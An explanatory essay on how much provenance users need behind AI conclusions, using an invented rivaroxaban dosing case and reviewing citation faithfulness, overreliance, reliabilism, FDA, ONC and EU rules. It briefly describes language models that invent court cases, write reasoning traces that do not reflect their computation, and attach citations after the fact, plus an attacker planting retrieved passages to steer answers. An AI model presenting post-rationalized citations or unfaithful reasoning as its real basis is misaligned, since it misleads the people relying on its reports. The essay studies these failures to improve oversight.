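# Making AI conclusions inspectable: how much provenance users need

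## What a user must be able to see behind an AI conclusion

The provenance of an AI system's conclusion is the record of which data it came from and what the system did with them. It matters most when someone acts on the conclusion and an error would do harm, as with a drug dose, a refused loan, a court filing or a research finding. Many systems that give such conclusions now run on large language models, programs that generate text and write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites lawyers who submitted a court brief without knowing that a language model had made up six cases in it.

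When an AI conclusion has a real source and sound reasoning but uses the wrong piece of data, the error is much harder to catch than an invented court case, which anyone can expose by looking it up.

### A dose that depends on one date

Take an invented patient, a man of 78 who weighs 70 kg and has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. His physician wants to prescribe rivaroxaban, a drug that hinders clotting, and asks an AI system for the dose. The answer depends on how well his kidneys work. The usual measure is creatinine clearance, the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys clear of the waste product creatinine each minute. The Cockcroft-Gault formula estimates it for a man from his age in years, his weight in kilograms and the creatinine level in his blood in mg/dL:

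clearance (mL/min) = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

The current US label for Xarelto (the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, last revised in March 2026) sets the dose for this condition. For patients above 50 mL/min, it is 20 mg once a day with the evening meal, and for those at 50 or below, it is 15 mg. The label specifies actual body weight for the calculation, so the man's 70 kg needs no adjustment.

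His creatinine today is 1.6 mg/dL. The formula gives 62 × 70 / (72 × 1.6) = 37.7 mL/min, so the dose is 15 mg. But his file also has a creatinine of 1.0 from a year ago, which gives 60.3 mL/min and a dose of 20 mg. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because for a man of his age and weight the dose changes at a creatinine of about 1.2.

If the system uses the old creatinine value, the man gets a third more of the drug each day than the label recommends for his kidney function. The FDA warns that rivaroxaban can cause serious or fatal bleeding. It tells prescribers to reassess kidney function periodically and adjust treatment accordingly, and to consider changing the dose or stopping the drug if a patient develops acute kidney failure. A physician who saw both creatinine values with their dates would learn that the man's kidney function has worsened within a year and that someone should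 find out how fast, which the physician could not tell from either dose alone.

The system's mistake is almost impossible to see in its answer because the only problem is the date of one input. The arithmetic for 20 mg is correct, the system read the label correctly, and a link to the label would lead to the genuine document.

### Reasoning traces, explanations, citations and provenance

Interfaces show users several kinds of material behind an answer. Users can easily confuse these kinds because they all look like reasons to believe the answer.

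A *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards its answer. It shows a user which steps the model put into words, but not whether those steps produced the answer or whether the facts the model started from were true or current. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that people often treat traces as accounts of provenance, despite evidence that traces do not faithfully represent what the model computed.

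Users of the big commercial models mostly do not get the raw trace. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, no setting returns it. A different model summarises the trace, and newer Claude models hide even the summary unless the developer requests it. OpenAI's equivalent page, *Reasoning models*, describes a similar arrangement, with no raw reasoning and a summary on request. Such a *trace summary* leaves open the same questions as the trace itself, and also whether the summarising model kept the part that mattered.

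Sometimes a summary is all a reader needs. In Anthropic's sample request, the model must find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summary lists three divisions that lead to the answer, 21. A reader can check every line because both starting numbers are in the question. A summary for the rivaroxaban dose could list equally tidy arithmetic, but the creatinine value comes from outside the question, and rechecking the arithmetic would not show that the value is a year old.

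A *post-hoc explanation* is a justification that the system writes after the answer is fixed. It supports the answer without showing how the system reached it. A competent writer can justify either dose. To justify 20 mg, the system might write that the man's clearance is above the label's threshold for lowering the dose, which is reasonable if one believes his clearance is 60.

A *citation* attaches a source to a claim. It shows the user where to look for support, but the user has to open the source to check that the support is there, and even then cannot tell whether the model used it. Citations can also be attached to the wrong claims. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about how long a character named Gabby lies in a coma in *The Choice*. The model's answer has citations on the word "novel" and on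 the title, which the question had already supplied, but none on the fact the user asked for, three months. A dose recommendation can easily have the same problem, citing the label for the threshold but giving no source for the creatinine value.

*Provenance* covers the data and the operations. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, the World Wide Web Consortium's provenance standard, define it more broadly, as a record of the people, institutions, things and activities involved in producing something. There may be no document to cite for a number that a system computes, so *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) treats the computations behind a data claim, its analytic provenance, separately from citations to outside sources. The same paper criticizes chatbots that show these computations by printing their Python code, because it is hard to tell which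 lines support which claim and many users cannot read code. For the rivaroxaban dose, the whole record would fit on a few lines: age, weight, the creatinine value with its date, the formula, and the threshold with its source.

Even a complete record of this kind does not establish that the laboratory measured correctly or that the formula suits this patient. A careless record establishes even less, because it may list data that the system read without showing what the conclusion was based on. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The painter used the paint while making the picture, but nobody would normally say that the picture derives from it. Similarly, if the dosing system read the man's entire laboratory history, a log entry reading "input: laboratory history" would be accurate but unhelpful, because that history contains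 both creatinine values and the record has to name the one that went into the formula.

Set side by side, the material behind the two doses looks like this:

| What the interface shows | 15 mg, from today's creatinine | 20 mg, from last year's creatinine |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 62 × 70 / (72 × 1.6) = 37.7, which is below 50, so 15 mg | 62 × 70 / (72 × 1.0) = 60.3, which is above 50, so 20 mg |
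| Post-hoc explanation | His reduced kidney function requires the lower dose | His kidney function is good enough for the higher dose |
| Citation | Dosing table of the US label | Dosing table of the US label |
| Provenance | Creatinine 1.6 mg/dL, measured today | Creatinine 1.0 mg/dL, measured a year ago |

A physician who happened to remember today's value would spot the 1.0 in the trace. Anyone else would see nothing wrong in the right-hand column until the last row.

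### Citation support and faithfulness

*Citation support* means that the cited source backs the claim. *Faithfulness* means that the model used the reasoning or source shown to reach its answer. A citation can fail at either one independently of the other.

Wallat and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question about the capital of Germany. The system uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it retrieves documents and passes them to the model along with the question. One document states that the capital is Berlin, and the model answers "Berlin" and cites that document. If the model took the answer from the document, the citation is both supported and faithful. But the model may well have produced the answer from its training and then found a document that matched, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. In that case the citation is supported but unfaithful,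 and the user sees exactly the same text.

The reverse also occurs. A model might infer the answer from a document on where the German parliament sits and cite that document, which nowhere states that Berlin is the capital. Here the source on display is the one the model used, and it does not support the claim. (In the formal definition that Wallat and colleagues adopt, this would not count as faithful, because they require support as well as a causal effect of the document on the answer. Keeping the two properties apart has the practical advantage that a tester can report which one failed.)

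Post-rationalization has been observed in experiments. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited the article on him. They then pasted four words of the model's answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead, even though the Ledger article was still available. On questions based on Wikipedia, roughly one in seven citations moved in this way.

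A physician checking the dose threshold mostly doesn't need faithfulness, because support is enough to check the claim. Suppose the model produces the figure of 50 mL/min from its training and attaches the current label afterwards. The physician can open the label, find the figure and be satisfied about today's prescription. But she cannot infer that the system will follow the label when the FDA next changes it. Wallat and colleagues make this a condition of faithful citation. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or get it from somewhere else.

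For the patient's own data, faithfulness matters much more. An interface might print "latest creatinine: 1.6, today" next to the recommendation because separate software fetches the newest value for display, while the model used the older value of 1.0. The displayed value is genuine and current, but the dose is still wrong, and the physician would have to redo the calculation to notice. This display is arguably worse than none, because it removes the doubt that might have made her look further.

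*ProvenAI* (2026) calls the general problem the citation-influence gap, the difference between the documents a system cites and those that affected its output. It recommends an audit trail that covers both, partly for security. Passages that the system retrieves but never cites can still influence the answer, so an attacker who gets a passage retrieved may shape a conclusion without that passage appearing among its sources.

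### Why more trust is not the goal

Such a display should help users judge when to trust the system, and an increase in their trust does not show that it does. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk about public life, the philosopher Onora O'Neill points out that people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. O'Neill argues that we should aim to place trust well and refuse it well, which requires judging whether someone is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand.

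The equivalent for AI advice is *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting the system's conclusions when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Accepting a wrong conclusion is *overreliance*, and rejecting a right one is *underreliance*. A physician who prescribes the incorrect 20 mg dose has overrelied on the system. If she rejects a correct recommendation of 15 mg, perhaps because the system made a mistake last week, she has underrelied on it, which is also bad for her patient.

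All of these terms describe what people do, whereas trust is an attitude that may not match their behavior. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, so a physician at the end of a long clinic may accept a dose from software she does not much trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people making decisions with AI advice and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence are not necessarily a guide to whether people rely on the advice appropriately. Users may give a system high ratings simply because it tends to agree with them.

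High accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose a dosing system is right in 90 of 100 cases and a physician accepts everything it recommends. Her prescriptions are 90% correct, which may be better than she would manage alone, and a survey would probably find her trust in the system well earned. Yet she has caught none of the ten errors. Raees and Papangelis likewise point out that users who follow all of an accurate system's advice can perform well while merely complying. If the purpose of showing evidence is to let a person catch the system's errors, those ten cases are the ones that count, and her overall score is a poor measure of how she handles them.

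Interfaces commonly show reasoning traces and post-hoc explanations, but in the user study behind *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, both made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether or not it was correct. Only arguments for and against the answer, shown together, helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The experiment simulated users who could not verify the answer and had to judge it by how convincing the text was. If the interface shows the physician the date of the creatinine value, however, she can compare it with the latest laboratory report.

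## Deciding how much evidence a conclusion must show

The physician in the rivaroxaban example can catch the wrong dose if she sees one creatinine value and its date. If the builder also showed her the full laboratory history, the whole drug label and every step of the calculation, she would probably read none of it at the end of a busy clinic. How much evidence to show depends on how likely an error is, how serious it would be and how much work the reader must do to find it. A builder can roughly estimate all three before designing the interface.

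### When a check pays

Let p be the chance that the conclusion is wrong, q the chance that the evidence on display lets the reader catch the error if there is one, L the loss she avoids by catching it, and c the cost of checking. If she accepts the conclusion unchecked, her expected loss is p × L. If she checks, she pays c every time and still suffers from the errors she misses, so her expected loss is c + p × (1 − q) × L. Checking is the better choice when

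p × q × L > c

Suppose a system is wrong 5% of the time, checking the evidence catches 60% of its errors, and each check takes $40 worth of the reader's time. Checking is worthwhile when an undetected error would cost more than $40 / (0.05 × 0.6), or about $1,333. If the builder adds a direct link to the decisive passage and a check costs only $4, the threshold drops to about $133. These figures are invented, but if the error and detection rates stay the same, the threshold is always proportional to the cost of checking. The link therefore makes many more conclusions worth checking, even though it doesn't make the system more accurate.

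Evidence that is cheap to check can also be nearly useless. Reading the arithmetic for the 20 mg dose might take $4 worth of time, but would rarely reveal an outdated creatinine value. If it exposes 2% of errors, it is worth reading only when an error would cost more than $4,000, three times the threshold for the slow $40 check.

L is the harm minus the cost of correcting the error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes this cost in its model, where a worker who detects an AI error has to redo the task.

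A builder can start with an upper limit for q. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the value of a piece of information as the gain in expected performance it would bring to a perfectly rational decision-maker. No real reader with the same information can expect to do better than this ideal reader. The citation of the dosing table is the same whether the dose is right or wrong, so it cannot help even an ideal reader tell them apart, but the date of the creatinine value can. Builders need user tests to find out how close real readers come to the ideal.

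A builder deciding whether to show more evidence should compare each addition with what is already shown. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives such a rule for chains of AI agents that pass work to one another: a more thorough check is worth having only if its extra cost is no greater than the extra loss it prevents. Suppose the $4 link exposes 60% of errors and reading the patient's whole file, for $40, exposes 90%. Compared with no check, reading the whole file is worthwhile if an error would cause a loss above about $889. Compared with the link, it costs $36 more and exposes another 30% of errors, so it is worthwhile only if the loss would be above $2,400. If the loss is between those two figures, a builder who compared the whole file only with no check would have the physician read it when the link was the better choice.

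Readers can also ignore the system, an option that *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) includes in its model. Suppose a right answer is worth V to the reader, relying on a wrong one does damage D, and a check costs c and always reveals an error. Checking is better than trusting if the chance that the answer is wrong is above c/D, and better than ignoring the answer if the chance that it is right is above c/V. Once c reaches VD / (V + D), no answer is worth checking. If V is $100 and D is $400, that limit is $80. If a display makes checking cost more than this, the reader's best option is either to trust the answer unchecked or to ignore it.

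### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out false alarms. Suppose readers wrongly reject 10% of the correct conclusions they check, and each rejection costs $200 in delay and repeated work. This adds 0.95 × 0.1 × $200 = $19 to the average cost of a check. The threshold rises from $1,333 to $1,967 for the slow check and from $133 to $767 for the link. Once a check is quick, the builder may gain more by preventing false alarms than by saving the reader a few more seconds.

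The formula also assumes that the person who checks bears the loss. In medicine, the physician spends time checking, but it is the patient who may bleed. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* separates the worker's interests from the institution's for a similar reason. If a hurried physician gives the patient's loss a tenth of its real weight, she starts checking when that loss reaches $13,333 instead of $1,333. The $4 link brings the threshold back to $1,333. Software can make checking cheaper, but it can do little to change how heavily she weighs the patient's loss.

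Many readers may also receive the same error. *AI-Augmented Research* points out that people who use the same AI summary share any mistake in it, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. If dosing software picks the old creatinine value for a thousand patients, one physician who notices and reports it may protect all of them. She considers only her own patient when deciding whether to check, so the builder should also count the other 999 when deciding how much evidence to show.

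### Why readers skip checks, and which checks help

The formula concerns what a reader should do, but people seem to behave in roughly this way too. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people choose, perhaps without noticing, between the effort of checking an AI's answer and the ease of accepting it. They attribute overreliance to this choice, whereas other researchers have often attributed it to cognitive bias or misplaced trust. On their account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier, which it didn't in many earlier experiments. For instance, when an AI answered questions about a text, reading its explanation took about as much effort as reading the text.

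Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance on hard mazes, where finding the exit unaided took real work, but made no difference on easy ones. Overreliance fell further when explanations were easier to follow and when correct answers paid more. The participants knew how much they would be paid for a correct answer, but a physician has to estimate both the chance of an error and the harm it would do. After weeks of correct doses, she may well guess too low.

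A check must also settle whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that people can use them to verify the answer. A highlighted path through a maze lets anyone verify that the maze has a way out, by following the path and checking that it crosses no walls. But when a program judges whether a film review is positive and highlights the words that influenced it, the reader still has to read the review to know whether the program was right, and a few glowing phrases from a hostile review could easily mislead her.

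Fok and Weld collected results for 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. In five tasks, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, where the explanation did not allow verification, the team did better than either alone in only three. In those three, it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, without the explanation. These results fit the argument well, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were published, and only five tasks allowed verification.

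In one of their thought experiments, a maze has three exits, and the AI names the nearest one and draws the path to it. The path shows that the exit is reachable but not that it is the nearest. To check that, the reader needs the paths to all three exits. Similarly, a creatinine value and its date cannot establish that the value is the latest. The physician also needs the other recent values, or at least a statement that the system searched the laboratory records up to today and found nothing newer.

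Fok and Weld also hold that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets the reader verify the conclusion. This is true if the reader is willing to redo the work. The physician must do so when the display shows today's creatinine but the model used the old value.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* is more favorable to explanations that only approximate a system's reasoning, arguing that they can improve users' understanding, help clinicians justify their decisions and make clinicians working with AI more accurate. The claim about accuracy is compatible with Fok and Weld's, since clinicians who simply follow an accurate system's advice also become more accurate.

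### Can a good track record replace inspection?

The main objection to demanding evidence for each conclusion is that users can trust an AI system without seeing inside it if tests show that it is accurate. Physicians prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they had good reason to, because experience showed that it was effective. On this view, a hospital that prefers a less accurate system because it is easier to explain will harm patients.

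Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed a philosophical version of this argument, called computational reliabilism, for computer simulations, which have far too many steps for a person to follow. They argue that researchers may still believe the results if the process is reliable, and that evidence of reliability includes validation, robustness tests, expert knowledge and past successes and failures. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend the argument to medical AI. They add that making an algorithm transparent usually requires a second algorithm to interpret it, and that users have no better reason to trust the second than the first.

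This is a serious problem for post-hoc explanations and trace summaries, but less so for provenance, because the physician can check a creatinine value against the laboratory's own report, which does not depend on the AI system.

Hardwig makes a broader form of the objection in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Nobody can personally check the evidence for most of what they believe, and Hardwig argues that someone who insisted on doing so would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Even researchers depend on one another. Hardwig describes a physics article with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. He argues that a lay person can rationally believe something because she has good reason to think that an expert has good reasons for it, provided the chain of trust ends with someone who has the evidence.

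When software recommends a rivaroxaban dose, the physician may trust it because the hospital approved it, and the hospital may have approved it because the vendor's tests went well. If none of them has checked which creatinine value the software used for this patient, the dose could be wrong. The test results are evidence about the system in general, but the physician needs to know whether it used the right data this time.

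An excellent record can even hide the error. Imagine software that always uses last year's creatinine. For 95 patients in 100, the old and new values lead to the same dose, so the software is right 95% of the time. For the other five, whose kidney function has changed, it is wrong every time. The man with the creatinine of 1.6 is one of the five, so the 95% figure doesn't help his physician judge whether his dose is right.

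Philosophers call this difficulty the generality problem. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* explains that any single judgment belongs to countless types, some far more reliable than others. Judging by sight is fairly reliable, for example, but identifying a maple by its leaves is much more reliable. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, proposes measuring an AI system's reliability on cases with similar inputs and similar conclusions. He cites software that inferred gender from photographs of faces and was about 99% accurate for white men but only 65.3% accurate for the group it served worst. The proposal is sensible, but to apply it to the man's dose, someone has to notice that his creatinine has changed, so the physician would need to see the evidence that the track record was supposed to make unnecessary.

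Defenders of reliabilism acknowledge part of this. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) discusses the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself soon after launch. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked properly, but the new rocket's horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the software to store. Durán argues that we should suspend our trust in an algorithm when conditions change, without necessarily abandoning it. He thinks checking every output would defeat the purpose of using algorithms, but accepts that critical outputs deserve scrutiny case by case.

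The objection still holds where a reader has nothing decisive to inspect. A program that classifies skin moles from photographs may be very accurate, but no passage or laboratory value will confirm that a mole is malignant before a biopsy does. Fok and Weld themselves think most tasks do not allow easy verification. In such cases, the most useful thing to display is the system's record on similar patients, including when and where the testing took place.

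The same holds when the system is much more accurate than its reader. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure, she should accept the AI's answer. They would call her reliance appropriate even if the answer proved wrong, because they judge reliance by what she could expect beforehand. When a system is very accurate, checks can also cost more than the errors they prevent. If it errs once in a thousand cases, the $40 check is worthwhile only when an error would cost more than about $66,667, and the $4 link only when it would cost more than about $6,667. The loss from a fatal bleed is well above both figures, but the loss from a wrong restaurant recommendation is not.

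A justified belief may not be enough to act on. Durán and Jongsma say that reliable results do not by themselves justify what a physician does with them. Smart, James and colleagues argue that some high-stakes uses also need sound human procedures for handling the machine's output. A physician may have excellent grounds for believing a prognosis and still have to ask what the patient wants before acting on it.

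### What a patient, a physician and an auditor need

In August 2022, Elizabeth Amirault was in severe pain at a hospital in Fort Wayne, Indiana. A nurse practitioner told her, "Your Narx Score is so high, I can't give you any narcotics," according to her account in KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*. She had never heard of the score, which comes from NarxCare, a system that tracks patients' use of controlled drugs.

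Patients usually can't judge how a score like NarxCare's works, so evidence about its method would help them little, but they do know their own lives. Durán describes a patient, Kathryn, whom NarxCare wrongly flagged for drug-seeking because prescriptions for her pets were listed under her name. Her physician could hardly have guessed this from the score, but Kathryn could have spotted the mistake within a minute from a list of the prescriptions.

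A lay person affected by a decision therefore needs to see the facts about her that decided it, in words she understands, and she needs someone who can correct those facts if they are wrong. For the rest, she mostly has to rely on experts. Hardwig says that a lay person can reasonably refuse to rely on an expert who is biased or dishonest, so she should also learn who produced the conclusion and what they stand to gain from it. The law may entitle her to more than this.

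The physician can judge the method but has little time, and someone else suffers if she is wrong. She needs enough evidence to work out the dose herself, on one screen if possible. For rivaroxaban, that means the few lines of the provenance record, the man's other recent creatinine values with the one the system used marked, and a link to the passage in the label. She doesn't need the full laboratory history unless something in those lines looks odd. If the conclusion rests on a judgment that no single fact settles, such as whether he is likely to fall, she also needs the main evidence against it.

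Auditors ask whether the system is fit for use at all, so they need the complete record, including data the system retrieved but never displayed. Their checks can be slower because the cost is spread over many patients. A $4,000 investigation that finds a fault affecting a thousand people costs $4 per person.

Auditors can seldom check every claim, and small samples reveal little about long documents. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) calculates how many claims an auditor must check. Suppose a report is equally likely to contain no false claims or two, and the auditor finds nothing wrong in a random sample. To be 80% sure that the whole report is sound, she must have checked 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80. To be 90% sure, she must have checked 7 out of 10, or 53 out of 80.

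A random sample of doses has a similar weakness. If the software fails only when kidney function has changed, and this affects 5% of patients, a random sample of 20 will include no affected patients more than a third of the time. An auditor who suspects this fault should pick patients whose old and new creatinine values call for different doses, and check which value the software used.

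## What law and professional standards require for consequential recommendations

Lawmakers, courts and intelligence agencies have already decided how much of the basis for a conclusion someone must show. Their requirements range from a few lines in a letter refusing a loan to 31 facts about a piece of hospital software. They differ mostly because they were meant for different readers.

### What the FDA expects a physician to be able to review

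US law treats much medical software as a medical device, so the FDA oversees it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that supports a health professional's decisions if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyze medical images or signals, it must work with medical information such as laboratory results, and it must support the professional's judgment without replacing it. Criterion 4 requires that the software be intended to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendations themselves.

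FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) explains how a developer can satisfy these criteria. The guidance is not binding, so developers may meet the law in other ways. Its examples of exempt software include programs that recommend how to use a prescription drug in line with its current label, as the rivaroxaban software does. Naming a single dose could count as directing the physician, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Whether the rivaroxaban software is exempt therefore depends largely on Criterion 4, for which the guidance recommends providing four kinds of information.

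The developer should first state the software's intended use, including which professionals and patients it is for. For the dosing software, that means physicians treating adults with atrial fibrillation. Without this statement, a physician might use it for a patient who takes rivaroxaban for another condition and needs a different dose.

Second, the developer should list the medical information the software needs as input and explain in plain language how to obtain it, why it matters and what quality it must have. For example, the developer of the dosing software could specify how recent a creatinine value must be.

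The third is a plain description of the method, the data and the validation. It should give the general approach, such as an expert panel, a statistical model or machine learning, and enough detail about the data for the physician to judge whether the patients in them resemble hers. It should also include the results of clinical studies and identify any groups of patients for whom the software's performance is untested or uneven. A few sentences would be enough for a program that applies the Cockcroft-Gault formula and a threshold from the label, but a model trained on hospital records would need much more.

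Under the last item, the output should give the relevant facts about the individual patient and what is known and unknown in the case, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

The FDA lets the first three items appear in "the software or labeling", so a builder can explain the method in a manual for the physician to look up when she wants to. The patient's own facts and the gaps in them must be in the software's output, so she should see them with every recommendation.

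This wording alone might not have exposed the old creatinine value, because a value of 1.0 from last year is not missing or corrupted and does not look unexpected. The FDA's worked examples are stricter. In one, software suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease based on their age and daily step count. It shows the date of the measurement along with the number of steps, and points out days with missing data. In another, software for kidney failure shows how the patient's information matches the criteria in the treatment guidelines and whether any expected input was absent from the record. A builder who follows these examples would show the date beside the creatinine value.

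The guidance also warns against information overload. It advises developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and make further detail available as appropriate. It adds that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their design meets Criterion 4.

The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive tasks to meet Criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. Under the guidance, software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events can be exempt from device requirements, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot.

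Software that fails Criterion 4 can still be legal, but it is regulated as a device, and depending on the risk, its maker may have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective before selling it. In practice, the law handles the dispute about whether a good track record can replace inspection by giving developers a choice. They can either let professionals inspect the basis of each recommendation or answer to a regulator for the software's performance. This choice exists only for software aimed at professionals. Software that makes recommendations to patients counts as a device no matter how well it shows the basis for them, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk products.

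### The 31 source attributes and their removal

A hospital needs to judge dosing software before the software recommends a dose for anyone. In December 2023, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the US health department's office for certifying electronic health record software, finalized the HTI-1 rule. From January 2025, certified record software that supplied a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to make 31 "source attributes" of the tool available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarizes them as who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, its validation and performance, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. ONC called such a list a model card, and others compared it to the nutrition label on food.

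The attributes overlap considerably with the first three items under Criterion 4, but none of them concerns the individual patient. A model card for the dosing software could list creatinine as an input and include test results, but the card would be the same for every patient, so it would not show which creatinine value the software had used for a particular patient.

ONC nevertheless promoted the cards to clinicians. Its leaflet *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), published the month before the requirement began, urged them to tell their leadership and software developers to "show me the source attributes!" A year later, on 22 December 2025, the health department, HHS (2025), announced a proposal, HTI-5, to abolish the requirement. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical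 utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

Nonalgorithmic reports that, by the time of the final rule, ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The department estimates the savings from HTI-5 at $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, which changes much besides the model cards.

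A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters agreed that clinicians seldom read the cards at the bedside but argued the cards were for the people who buy, govern and monitor a hospital's software. The California Attorney General (2026) argued in a letter that the cards reveal whether a system might produce biased or incorrect conclusions, for instance by describing the patients in its training data.

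The commenters had the better argument about readers. A physician has little reason to open a document that is the same whether a recommended dose is right or wrong. Her ignoring it doesn't show that it is useless to a committee deciding whether to buy the software, which may need to read it only once per version. ONC's reliance on the FDA also leaves a gap, because software that meets Criterion 4 is exempt from the FDA's device rules. The guidance still recommends that the developer describe the data and validation, but the FDA does not review the software before hospitals start using it.

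ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. It removed only 14 of the 60 certification criteria, down from the 34 it had proposed to remove, but it kept the plan to drop the model card requirement. According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), developers will no longer have to display the source attributes, keep them up to date, or carry out the risk management that HTI-1 required for predictive tools. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, the government's audit office, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, with a few provisions following on 1 January. The model card requirement therefore remains formally in force until the end of December.

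Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts, request them again with every update, and record how often staff override the software. It cites a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human clinical review raised the figure to 84%, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The companies supplying the AI earn part of their pay from savings on denials. A model card that listed who paid for such a tool would have given a buyer a reason to look into its denials, but records of individual cases were needed to show how often reviewers disagreed with the AI.

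### What EU law owes the person affected

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit inadequate. The customer, called CK in the court papers, wanted to know how the company had reached this result, and the dispute went to the Court of Justice of the European Union as case C-203/22.

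Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, people subject to certain fully automated decisions have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this entitles them to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, and clear enough for the person to understand the decision and contest it. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy the law, because the person could not make sense of either.

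The Court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. The rivaroxaban patient whose software used last year's creatinine could be told in one sentence that, at his age and weight, the software would have recommended 15 mg instead of 20 mg if the creatinine value had been above about 1.2. He could understand that without knowing the formula, but to notice that the value was outdated, he would also need to know which creatinine result the software used and its date.

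Companies often object that such explanations would reveal trade secrets. The Court held that a company making this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would endanger a trade secret, but the Court ruled that a member state may not decide the outcome in advance with such a rule.

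The right is limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. A physician who properly reviews a recommended dose makes the decision herself, so her patient probably cannot invoke the right. But companies cannot avoid it simply by having one company produce a score and another act on it. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

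The EU AI Act extends the requirement for explanation to some decisions that people make with an AI system's help. The *provider* develops the system, and the *deployer*, such as a bank or hospital, uses it. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks, required input data and human oversight measures. Where appropriate, they must also cover its training data and its performance for particular groups of people. This list is close to the one ONC has just abolished, and both describe the system in general, but the Act also calls for information that helps deployers interpret individual outputs.

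Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of certain decisions that deployers base on the output of high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The annex includes credit scoring, recruitment and the triage of emergency patients, but not dosing software. If the Act treats dosing software as high-risk at all, it does so because the software is a medical device, and Article 86 does not cover that group. A patient given the wrong dose would therefore have a weaker claim to an explanation under this article than someone refused a loan.

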